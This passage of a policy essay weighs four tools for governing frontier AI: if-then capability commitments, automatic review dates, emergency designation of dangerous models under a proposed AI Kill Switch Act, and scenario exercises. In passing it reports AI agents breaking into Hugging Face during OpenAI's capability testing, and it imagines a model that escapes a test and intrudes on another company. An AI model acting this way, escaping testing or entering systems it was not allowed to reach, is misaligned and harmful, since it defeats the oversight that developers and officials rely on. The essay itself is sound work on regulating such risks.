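| If-then commitment | Stricter duties start when a test shows the ability | The same, if the company has to run the test |
| Automatic review date | Officials may not look for up to a year | The same |
| Emergency designation | Officials can act within days if they know about the model | The same, unless the power has a size limit |
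| Scenario exercise | No new duty, but officials have practised their response | The same |

An if-then commitment sets out in advance what a developer must do if its model reaches a certain ability. As Holden Karnofsky described the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer whose model can do X must have protections Y in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, a law might say that if a model can break into a well-defended network in 2 out of 10 attempts, its developer may test it without safeguards only on machines with no outside connection. The rule would take effect whenever a model first reached that success rate, whether in 2027 or 2040, and would require nothing if no model ever did.

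This is the closest of the four to a duty that grows with capability, but it has two serious problems. First, someone has to measure the ability, and the agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring it. Protections would therefore have to start before the test, either at a lower level of ability or for any model that might plausibly pass. Second, most existing commitments of this kind are voluntary. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines. SB 53 makes companies publish their capability thresholds but lets them change the thresholds later. A legislature could set the thresholds itself, but it would then have to keep the tests up to date.

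An automatic review date makes officials re-examine a definition even when nobody is complaining about it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such reviews but reports that American agencies often treat them as a formality. It also recommends a purpose clause, so that reviewers and courts know what the proxy was for. California's annual review has a stated purpose but leads only to advice. A review could have more effect if the law set a default for when nobody acts, such as the threshold expiring unless officials renew it. Legislators could also list events that trigger an early review, such as an independent finding that a model below the threshold matches the best ones above it.

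Designating individual models as dangerous in an emergency is faster. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model the department considered too dangerous. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* reports that the bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and, generally, to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computation. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

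Those limits would exempt the small company in the table. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's main training run at about $5.6 million, less than 6% of the bill's minimum. Such a limit makes sense for routine paperwork, which a small company can't easily afford, but not for an emergency power that officials should rarely use. The EU's power of designation has no such minimum. Without the limit, controls on how officials use the power would matter more, such as the written findings and 30-day expiry that the Atlantic Council proposes. Officials can't use an emergency power on a model they have never heard of, which is why Arnold and Llerena emphasize reports about unreleased models.

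In a scenario exercise, officials work through an imagined event with the laws and staff they have. The exercise creates no duties and is easy to forget, but it costs little and doesn't require agreement on probabilities. The British government's "Take-Off" scenario would suit an exercise about early AGI. Organisers could have run a more modest one in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, about a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company without injuring anyone. They would have asked California's emergency office when it expected to receive the developer's report. The office would then have had seven months to tell the Legislature that the law might not require one.
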